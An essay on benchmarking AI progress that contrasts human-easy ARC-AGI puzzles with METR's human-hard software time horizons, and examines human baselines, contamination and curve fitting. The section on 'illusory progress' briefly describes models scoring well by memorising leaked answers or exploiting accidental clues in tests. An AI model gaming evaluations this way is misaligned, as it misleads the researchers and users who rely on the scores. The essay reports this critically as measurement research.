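# Measuring AI progress with tasks that are easy or hard for people

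## What human-easy and human-hard tests measure, and why they can disagree

Researchers judge progress in artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that anyone can compare a new model with older ones. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the basic method as splitting the data into a training part, which developers can use however they like, and a test part, which is used to rank their models. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it.

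Some benchmarks consist of human-easy tasks, which most people without special training get right in seconds or minutes. Others consist of human-hard tasks, which need expertise or hours of work, or which most people fail. Models that can do hours of expert work have often had trouble with puzzles that untrained people solve in a few minutes.

OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025, is the clearest case of the two kinds of test disagreeing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled professional that long. The estimate is based on o3's record on software and research-engineering tasks of many lengths. That same spring, o3 scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that the non-profit ARC Prize designed to be easy for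 people and hard for AI (ARC Prize, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). Members of the public succeeded in 62% of their attempts on the candidate puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), and other ways of counting give somewhat higher figures.

So a reader in spring 2025 could conclude that AI was close to doing an afternoon's professional work, or that it lacked a kind of reasoning most people have, and could cite a careful measurement for either conclusion. Both results are now out of date. In May 2026 METR, the evaluation group behind the time horizon, added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. How one model could support both conclusions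 at the same time still needs explaining.

### The parts of a benchmark

A task family is a set of tasks of one kind that testers score together. ARC-AGI-2 is one family. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid. The tasks that Kwa and colleagues used are more varied, though nearly all concern software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster.

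A human baseline is the measured success rate or completion time of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI, and the choice of group matters as much as the figure. Kwa and colleagues timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years' experience on average. ARC Prize paid 407 people from many occupations to solve puzzles in a conference room. The two assessments of o3 therefore differ in the people they compare it with as well as in the tasks they use.

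A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, saturated quickly. The best scores stayed around 34% until early 2024, and by the end of that year a preview version of o3 had reached 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. The opposite problem is the floor effect, where scores are so near zero that real improvement does not show. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. o3's score of 2.9% is below that threshold, so it would be a mistake to say that o3 had a twentieth of human ability.

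Contamination means that the answers to a test were in the model's training data. This can easily happen with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, because its tasks come from real bugs in large open-source projects, and the programmers' fixes are on the public web, where AI developers collect training text. A model may then reproduce a fix that it could not have devised. Kwa and colleagues guarded against this by also testing models on a small set of changes to METR's own private code.

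### Why human difficulty and machine difficulty come apart

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already play checkers or answer intelligence-test questions at an adult level, yet nobody could build a machine that saw and moved as well as a one-year-old. Moravec argued that natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning, in his account, evolved recently, and people find it laborious because their brains are not well adapted to it. If he is right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it requires.

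Language models have no such evolutionary past, but their training may play a similar role. A model trained on a huge amount of public code has had more practice at repairing programs than any person could get in a lifetime. It has had much less practice at anything that people learn by looking. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, an analysis of older models, takes a puzzle that OpenAI's o1-mini could solve and duplicates every row and column, which makes the grid four times as large without changing the rule. The two versions look about equally hard to a person, but o1-mini consistently failed the larger one. The model takes in a grid as a long string of digits, so with a larger grid it has to combine digits that are further apart, and do so exactly.

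One of the software tasks, writing a 56-minute data converter, requires inferring conversion rules from example files and applying them to new data. This is broadly the same skill that an ARC puzzle requires. According to the fitted curve, a model with a 110-minute horizon should succeed at 56-minute tasks more often than not, yet the same model solves almost none of ARC's coloured grids. This suggests that the material and its format account for much of the difference.

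The current word for this unevenness is "jagged", which METR uses for AI abilities that are uneven relative to human ones. METR expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single model might manage day-long tasks in one field and fail at tasks of a few minutes in another. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, at areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth at different absolute levels.

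Newer models are also jagged, but in different places. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but scored low on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games. The low score was partly due to the harness, the software that gives a model its memory, tools and turns during a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to two changes in the harness, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories. Models can also perform unevenly across tasks that are all hard for people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's tests in November 2026 found continued rapid gains on tasks that a computer can check, but when METR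 asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

Examiners can test people on a few abilities and infer the rest because human abilities tend to go together. For example, an engineer who can speed up a trading simulator can almost certainly follow a pattern of coloured squares. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, warns that a model's test performance may not correlate with its real-world performance the way it does for humans. If a model's abilities don't go together in this way, human-easy and human-hard tests measure different things, so a model can pass one and fail the other without contradiction.

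### The case for each kind of test

Human-hard tasks are attractive because they resemble work somebody would pay for. Kwa and colleagues complain that benchmarks often consist of artificial tasks, and that their makers often choose items because current models fail them, which biases the comparison with people. In their own suite, a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step in a real software project. Tasks of about an hour are the shortest that could stand alone as economically relevant projects, and eight-hour tasks are valuable projects. A model's gains on such a suite at least concern activities that matter outside the test.

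The resemblance is limited because the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR itself calls them much "cleaner" than real work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks in their collection, although performance on those was improving at a similar rate. Long tasks also make it hard to diagnose why a model failed. A low score might reflect missing knowledge, a bad choice of tool or a lack of persistence, and the score alone doesn't show which. When Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, they attributed half to the model abandoning the task too early and only seven to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic.

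A model's score on human-easy tasks has fewer possible explanations. ARC puzzles require only elementary notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, with no need for language or facts about the world. Among ARC Prize's participants, performance had no clear relationship with occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. A model that fails these puzzles therefore lacks an ability that people have regardless of profession and presumably use whenever they face something unfamiliar at work. An expert-level benchmark could fail to reveal this gap entirely, because a model with enough stored knowledge might seldom need that ability.

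But failure shows little more than that a model is "missing something". The results with enlarged grids suggest that some failures come from misreading the picture rather than from faulty reasoning. ARC Prize also designs its puzzles to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low score at launch partly reflects how it chose them. Success is even less conclusive. When GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the result a major milestone but explicitly did not claim that the model had general intelligence.

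### Three meanings of "illusory progress"

Critics who point to scores like o3's 2.9% sometimes conclude that AI progress is illusory. "Illusory" can refer to three different complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One complaint is that scores sometimes rise because models have memorised the answers or been given them. Contamination is the obvious case, but Mitchell lists subtler ones. A model may have trained on items so similar to the test that it can match patterns without any general reasoning, or it may exploit an accidental clue. One system that identified malignant skin cancers from photographs relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler. Entrants can also learn about a hidden test from their scores, because each score reveals a little about which approaches work. ARC Prize and its predecessors used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four contests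 from 2020 to 2024, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them.

It is usually hard to establish how much a leak contributed to a score. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The preview scored 76% on that benchmark with limited computing power, whereas the public o3, which OpenAI had not trained directly on the puzzles, scored 53%. The extra practice may explain some of the difference, but the public version was also a different model and had less computing power during the test, so the comparison cannot separate these causes. Tasks that no developer has seen would be a better check.

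A second complaint is that developers and newspapers report a model's real gain on one task family as a general one. Mitchell criticized a headline in *Nature* announcing that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, a claim based on benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension". Mitchell points out that doing better than people on a test with that name is not the same as comprehending better than they do. The way results reach the public makes this mistake easy. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that companies' press releases and blog posts, each highlighting a selection of benchmarks, now largely define the state of the art. Checking whether a gain is general requires tasks from another family, because the model would legitimately pass new items from the same one.

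Some evidence suggests that model rankings carry over between tests better than scores do. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes an experiment in which researchers built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible, matching only its size, and retrained the main image models of the period on it. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies, however, generally do not carry over, even between similar datasets. A claim that one model is better than another may therefore hold on a new test even when a claim that a model is "human-level" does not.

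The remaining complaint is that the scale can hide steady progress. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps, a model must get every step right to score, and errors at each step are independent. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves about 3% of such puzzles. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. As the model steadily improves at each step, its published score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles work like this, with each step depending on the result of the one before.

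The same arithmetic can make a large gain look small. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's o1-pro scored 23.3% at its low setting and o3 scored 53%. On the newer ARC-AGI-2, they scored 0.9% and 3.0%, a difference of two or three puzzles out of 120, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would have seen almost no progress.

Time horizons can also distort the picture of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on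 the usual chart.

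## Establishing how hard a task is for people

Time horizons are calculated from human completion times, and claims that a model is above or below human level depend on a human score. To get either, researchers typically choose a group of people, give them the task under conditions close to the model's, record who succeeds and how long it takes, and combine the results into one figure. How they carry out each step can make the same task look easier or harder.

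Difficulty also has more than one meaning, as three invented tasks show. Copying 2,000 digits from paper into a spreadsheet might take 40 minutes, but almost anyone can do it. A short trick question takes a minute, and most people get it wrong. A cardiologist can spot an abnormal rhythm on a heart trace in 30 seconds, after years of training. The copying is hardest by completion time, the trick question by success rate among people with the relevant training, and the heart trace by required expertise. METR's scale uses completion time, whereas ARC Prize reports success rates, so "hard for people" means different things in the two tests.

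### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

METR hires professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They lack the background that an employee would have, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in a normal job. Writing for METR, one of the time-horizon study's main authors notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Hiring faster people would shorten the human time for every task, and therefore every model's horizon, even though the models' results would be the same.

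*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that tests of general ability use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. ARC Prize came closer to this than most benchmark makers. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* that the organization screened about 400 people demographically before giving them ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that the average person scored 66%.

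Other published averages for ARC-AGI-2 are as low as 60%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the averages were calculated and which puzzles they included. Chollet and colleagues' 62% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, on candidate puzzles including some that ARC Prize later dropped, and the 60% may be a rounded version of it. Kamradt described the 66% as the average person's score, which can differ from the share of successful attempts even when both are calculated from the same data. If one person solves four puzzles out of ten and another solves two out of two, half of all attempts succeed, but the average person scores 70%. Dropping the puzzles that hardly anyone solved would also raise the average. A model that scored 64% could therefore be above or below "the average human", depending on the figure chosen.

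ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it. This rule shows that a puzzle is solvable, but not that most people find it easy. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is about a 62% chance that at least two succeed and the puzzle is kept. The rule also supports a much higher human score than the average participant's 66%. Kamradt said that the combined answers of five to ten people include a correct solution to every puzzle, which gives the group a score of 100%.

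SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, social sense and verbal tricks, has a far smaller sample of people. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Its makers call the sample small, and they have crossed out an earlier statement that people outperformed every model. The best model had then scored 81.9%, and nine people are too few to establish a gap of 1.8 points. If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the average of nine people would be uncertain by about eight points in either direction. With 400 people and the same spread, the uncertainty would be about one point.

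Some benchmark makers compare models with the best person instead of the average one. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, used 24 experts. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Even if a model and two experts were equally good and luck alone decided their order, the model would beat both experts only one time in three. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part and to justify summarizing human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

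It is hard to test people and AI systems under equal conditions, especially now that people work with AI. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. *WeirdML time horizons* points out that METR let people use language models on one part of its suite, the AI research tasks known as RE-Bench. The human times for WeirdML, another machine-learning benchmark, assume a researcher with no AI help. AI help shortens the human time for a task, which also shortens the horizon of any model measured against it. Conditions can also change over time. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* mentions tasks that depend on outside websites, which may have become easier or harder since METR collected the human times.

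Measuring a success rate also requires a correct answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. People agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average. On a benchmark that asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", the official answer is unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A model that answered as most people do would be marked wrong. On questions like these, a low human score may reflect problems with the key more than the difficulty of the questions. ARC puzzles are less prone to this problem because their answers are much less a matter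 of opinion.

### Turning several attempts into one time

Suppose four engineers attempt the same task. Three succeed, after one, two and four hours, and the fourth is still working when an eight-hour limit runs out. The success rate is 75%, but the estimated completion time depends on how it is calculated.

| Method | Human time |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the three successes | 2 h |
| Arithmetic mean of the three successes | 2 h 20 min |
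| Geometric mean of all four, treating the failure as a success at eight hours | 2 h 50 min |
| Survival analysis, treating the failure as "more than eight hours" | about 3 h 15 min |

METR averages the times of successful attempts using the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the product of the three times. A person who takes twice as long as usual therefore exactly cancels one who takes half as long. The arithmetic mean gives slow people more weight. It is 17% higher in this example, and METR estimates that it would raise the averages in its own data by about 25%.

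The last row uses survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It counts the fourth engineer's time as more than eight hours, without assigning it an exact value. The figure in the table is based on the assumption that the logarithms of completion times follow a bell curve.

METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. That is a reasonable worry. If the fourth engineer had quit after 30 minutes to take another job, the attempt would show only that the task takes longer than half an hour, which the successes already suggest. A wrong answer after three hours is even harder to convert into a completion time. Motivation also matters. METR paid people extra for speed or success, according to a summary of the study by Kwa and colleagues, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time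 Horizons?* reports that METR has played down its human success rates because participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks.

However, leaving out every failure can hide how much longer one task is than another. A contributor to HCAST, the largest part of METR's suite, gives an example in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. One task takes people between one and ten hours, with all times equally likely, and another takes between one and a hundred, also with all times equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks will be spread evenly between one and eight, so the tasks will seem equally long, even though about 78% of people would finish the first and only 7% the second.

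*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measured how much these choices matter. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the models' horizons widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could really be 52 minutes or more than four and a half hours.

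The doubling time, which is how long horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected if an error changes all human times by the same proportion. If every human time should be 40% longer, a rise from one hour to two becomes a rise from 1.4 hours to 2.8, which is still one doubling. The human data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving on METR's tasks than of any one model's horizon.

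### Long tasks that nobody has timed

This defence fails if the error grows with the length of the task, and METR has the fewest measurements for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite METR released in January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. In the previous suite, it had measured six out of 14. METR estimates the times for the other tasks, and these estimates can be badly wrong. The HCAST contributor found that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

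Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the METR author, has pointed out that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort METR's estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check it. Suppose horizons rise from one hour to eight in a year, doubling three times, or once every four months. If the people who did the one-hour tasks would have needed 16 hours for the "eight-hour" ones, then the horizons of the same models doubled four times, or once every three months.

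Measuring more of the long tasks would be the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work. A commenter under *You're gonna need a bigger boat* wrote that the human data for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years and was still incomplete. For very long tasks, one person's working time may not be the right measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that a month of software work usually splits into parts that several people can do at once, whereas an hour of debugging does not. Cotra, who works at METR, reports Cunningham's suggestion to use the calendar time that a large team would need.

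### Estimating difficulty without timing everyone

One way around the cost is to infer human times from the results of AI models. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They start with a table of which models solved which tasks. From it they estimate an ability θ for each model, a difficulty b for each task, and a number a for how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model solves a task is

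P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

These difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues compare them with the human times for METR's original 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time rises roughly linearly with difficulty, b, which accounts for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute task should take a person nearly two hours. This conversion lets them estimate human times for other benchmarks without recruiting anyone. They find that time horizons double about every six months, close to METR's own result.

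That agreement, which they describe as independent validation, is only partly independent, because any consistent error in METR's human times carries over into the conversion. BRIDGE also assumes that tasks that are hard for models take people a long time, which human-easy tests call into question. Most models failed nearly every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in 2025, so the method would have assigned those puzzles a long human time, although Kamradt puts the actual time at a minute or two. Even within software, model results are a poor guide to where a task belongs between two and thirty minutes, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in that range. BRIDGE is best suited to filling gaps among tasks similar to those that METR has already timed.

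Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a scale that does not use time at all. They define a task's level by the share p of the world's population that would succeed at it:

L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Each of 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning and knowledge, has its own scale and its own estimated base. "Human level" then no longer depends on which nine or 400 people took a particular test.

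Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues estimate p. They take questions with known success rates from sources such as PISA, an international test of school students. They describe the students and the question to a language model and ask it to predict the success rate for all of humanity, allowing for differences in age and schooling and for what people forget after leaving school. As a check, they had the model predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best versions made only small errors. This is encouraging, but extrapolating from a subgroup of students to the full sample is a much smaller step than extrapolating from students to everyone alive.

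The scale also leaves out some of what the other tests measure. Romero and colleagues excluded questions that need pictures, so they did not calibrate it on visual puzzles like ARC's. The scale does not measure how long a task takes, either. A professional needs about an hour to write METR's data converter and a full working day to speed up its trading simulator, but both tasks would be at level 3 if only one person in a thousand could do each.

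## Using human completion time as a scale for AI ability

Once researchers know how long each task takes people, they can describe a model's ability in minutes or hours, which most people find easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar test. This conversion assumes that tasks get harder for AI in a regular way as the time they take people increases.

### From success rates to a time horizon

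A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not to how long the model can work. It is usually stated for a 50% success rate. According to METR, when models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

METR has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. A straight line through the success rates would eventually drop below 0% or rise above 100%, so METR works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% gives odds of 4, and a rate of 50% gives odds of 1. The natural logarithm of the odds can be any positive or negative number, and it is zero when the success rate is 50%.

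METR then assumes that these log-odds fall by a fixed amount, β, each time the human time t doubles:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2 t

Here p is the chance of success, and α is the log-odds on a one-minute task if t is in minutes. At the 50% horizon, h, the log-odds are zero, so α must equal β log2 h. Putting this into the equation and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

The difference between log2 h and log2 t is the number of doublings that separate the task from the horizon. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, which is roughly the average on METR's own tasks, the formula gives these success rates:

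| Human time | Distance from the horizon | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 5.9 doublings below | 97% |
| 15 min | 2 doublings below | 77% |
| 30 min | 1 doubling below | 65% |
| 1 h | at the horizon | 50% |
| 2 h | 1 doubling above | 35% |
| 4 h | 2 doublings above | 23% |
| 8 h | 3 doublings above | 14% |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer. This model fails about a third of half-hour tasks, reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and completes one in seven eight-hour tasks. With a β of 2, it would succeed at 88% of half-hour tasks and 12% of two-hour ones. METR sometimes writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the slope of the same curve from 0.6 to 0.87, so published values of β need some care.

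METR estimates both h and β from the results. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-minute tasks and 30% of two-hour tasks. Its log-odds are 1.39 and −0.85. That is a fall of 2.23 over 3.9 doublings of task length, so β is about 0.57. The log-odds reach zero 2.4 doublings above eight minutes, which puts the horizon at about 43 minutes. With hundreds of tasks, no curve passes through every point, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

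The estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and it can fall when a model's results improve. In a March 2026 note, METR rescored every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR also tried other reasonable curves on the same data, and the resulting horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5.

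The formula also doesn't describe how models fail. If a task were a chain of steps, each with the same chance of going wrong, and the number of steps rose in proportion to human time, the success rate of the model in the table would halve with every additional hour. It would complete 25% of two-hour tasks but only 0.4% of eight-hour ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares both kinds of curve on mathematical programming problems. Both gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons. The choice of curve therefore matters most for predictions about tasks much longer than the horizon.

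### METR's 2025 study and the trend since

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, using 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take people between one and 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were research-engineering tasks, each rated at eight hours. They tested 12 leading models released since 2019, with about eight attempts per task. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, about four minutes for GPT-4 and 110 minutes for o3.

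The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. Horizons doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The increase from two seconds to 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, slightly faster than the fitted rate because o3 was above the long-run trend. The horizons were estimated without using release dates, so the exponential growth is an observation rather than an assumption of the method.

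Growth has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

### Could another set of tasks give any horizon at all?

Soon after METR published its scale, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the scale itself in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call the combination of duration and accuracy arbitrary. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time they need to answer a question also depends on how much reasoning it takes, what they already know and what tools they have. Marcus and Davis conclude that one could assemble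 a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on each. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then reflect METR's choice of tasks more than anything about GPT-4.

With a four-minute horizon and a β of 0.6, GPT-4 should complete 86% of 30-second tasks and 20% of 20-minute ones. For it to score 50% on both collections, someone would have to pick unusually hard short tasks and unusually easy long ones. Marcus and Davis did not build such collections, but METR's own results suggest that tasks vary enough in difficulty to make this possible. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A test built from the tasks it always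 solved would give it a far longer horizon than one built from the tasks it always failed, even though people would take about as long on both.

One of METR's rules is that a task must be a single piece of work that cannot easily be split into independent parts, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This excludes part of the construction, because counting the words in a long passage can be split in the same way and should not count as a long task. The rule still allows a question that takes 20 minutes because it needs a lot of reading.

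Kwa and colleagues accept that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. They argue that easier tasks raise every model's horizon together, so they have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon. One of them repeated this in a clarification that METR published in January 2026, writing that the exact figures matter less than the slope of the long-run trend. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from one hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

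This answers the objection as it applies to the pace of progress, provided that a change of tasks, like a consistent error in the human times, multiplies every model's horizon by about the same number. But forecast dates would still change. Going from 30 seconds to 20 minutes is a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings, which take three years at 207 days each. A prediction of when AI will manage month-long projects would move by the same amount. The clarification describes that date and the slope as among the study's most important results.

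The proviso also holds only roughly. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that SWE-bench's human times, which assume an engineer who knows the code, understate how long the easier repairs would take an outsider. METR (2026) reported that even revising its own task suite changed the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis varied the human times of METR's existing tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but it cannot show what would happen with different tasks. Growth is rapid and exponential in all these versions, but the choice of tasks can change its measured rate by a factor of two.

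Marcus and Davis also complain that the chart doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do. Pointing to the trend doesn't address this. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours.

### Whether longer for people means harder for AI

The slope β shows how strongly a model's success depends on how long the task takes people. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR treated a time horizon as meaningless for a benchmark if most models had a β below 0.25. With a β of 0.25, a model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at 27% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 8% if β were 0.6.

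Human completion time predicts model success well on METR's own tasks. When Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all models, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in those averages. The relationship is even stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, although METR suspects that the harder problems there are hard for reasons besides length. A problem that needs a cleverer idea may take people longer and also cause models to fail, in which case human time predicts difficulty even though length isn't what makes the problem difficult.

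Completion time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues had contractors and regular maintainers fix the same issues in METR's private code, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Since a model also starts without knowing the code, an outsider's time is probably the fairer measure of how hard the task is for a model.

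Video length is a much poorer predictor of AI success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. METR calculated that Gemini's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. This could have been because much of the footage in long videos was irrelevant to the questions, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video is needed for the answer. Doubling the relevant footage lowered success by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance.

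On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relationship with o1's success. This surprised METR, because price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs and the jobs resemble METR's own tasks. In January 2026 the study's author still had no explanation.

However, neither result directly tests human completion time. A person answering a question about an hour-long video can skip through it, and METR could not find data on how long people take. Freelance prices presumably also depend on how urgently the client wants the work and how many people bid for it. Both results are good reasons not to use a convenient substitute for human time, but they are weaker evidence against using human time itself.

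A large study of office work comes closer to a direct test. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. They had 41 language models attempt the tasks and asked people with experience of the job to rate the results. They counted a result as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of results met that standard. A tenfold increase in human completion time lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, which reduces a 60% success rate to about 53%. METR's typical β of 0.6 per doubling is equivalent to 2.0 per tenfold increase, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 17%.

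A time horizon means very little on such a flat curve. Mertens and colleagues fitted their curve to a mixture of models, and it reaches 50% success at roughly 100 hours of human time. METR would give most of those models time horizons of minutes or hours. If success rates rose by five percentage points at every task length, the 100-hour horizon would become more than five times longer.

The method may explain some of the flatness. Raters reported how long each task takes, and errors in those figures would hide part of any real relationship. Mertens and colleagues also used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would save little time, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. But these effects would have to be very large to explain why the slope is so far from METR's. In about half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues could not detect any decline with task length.

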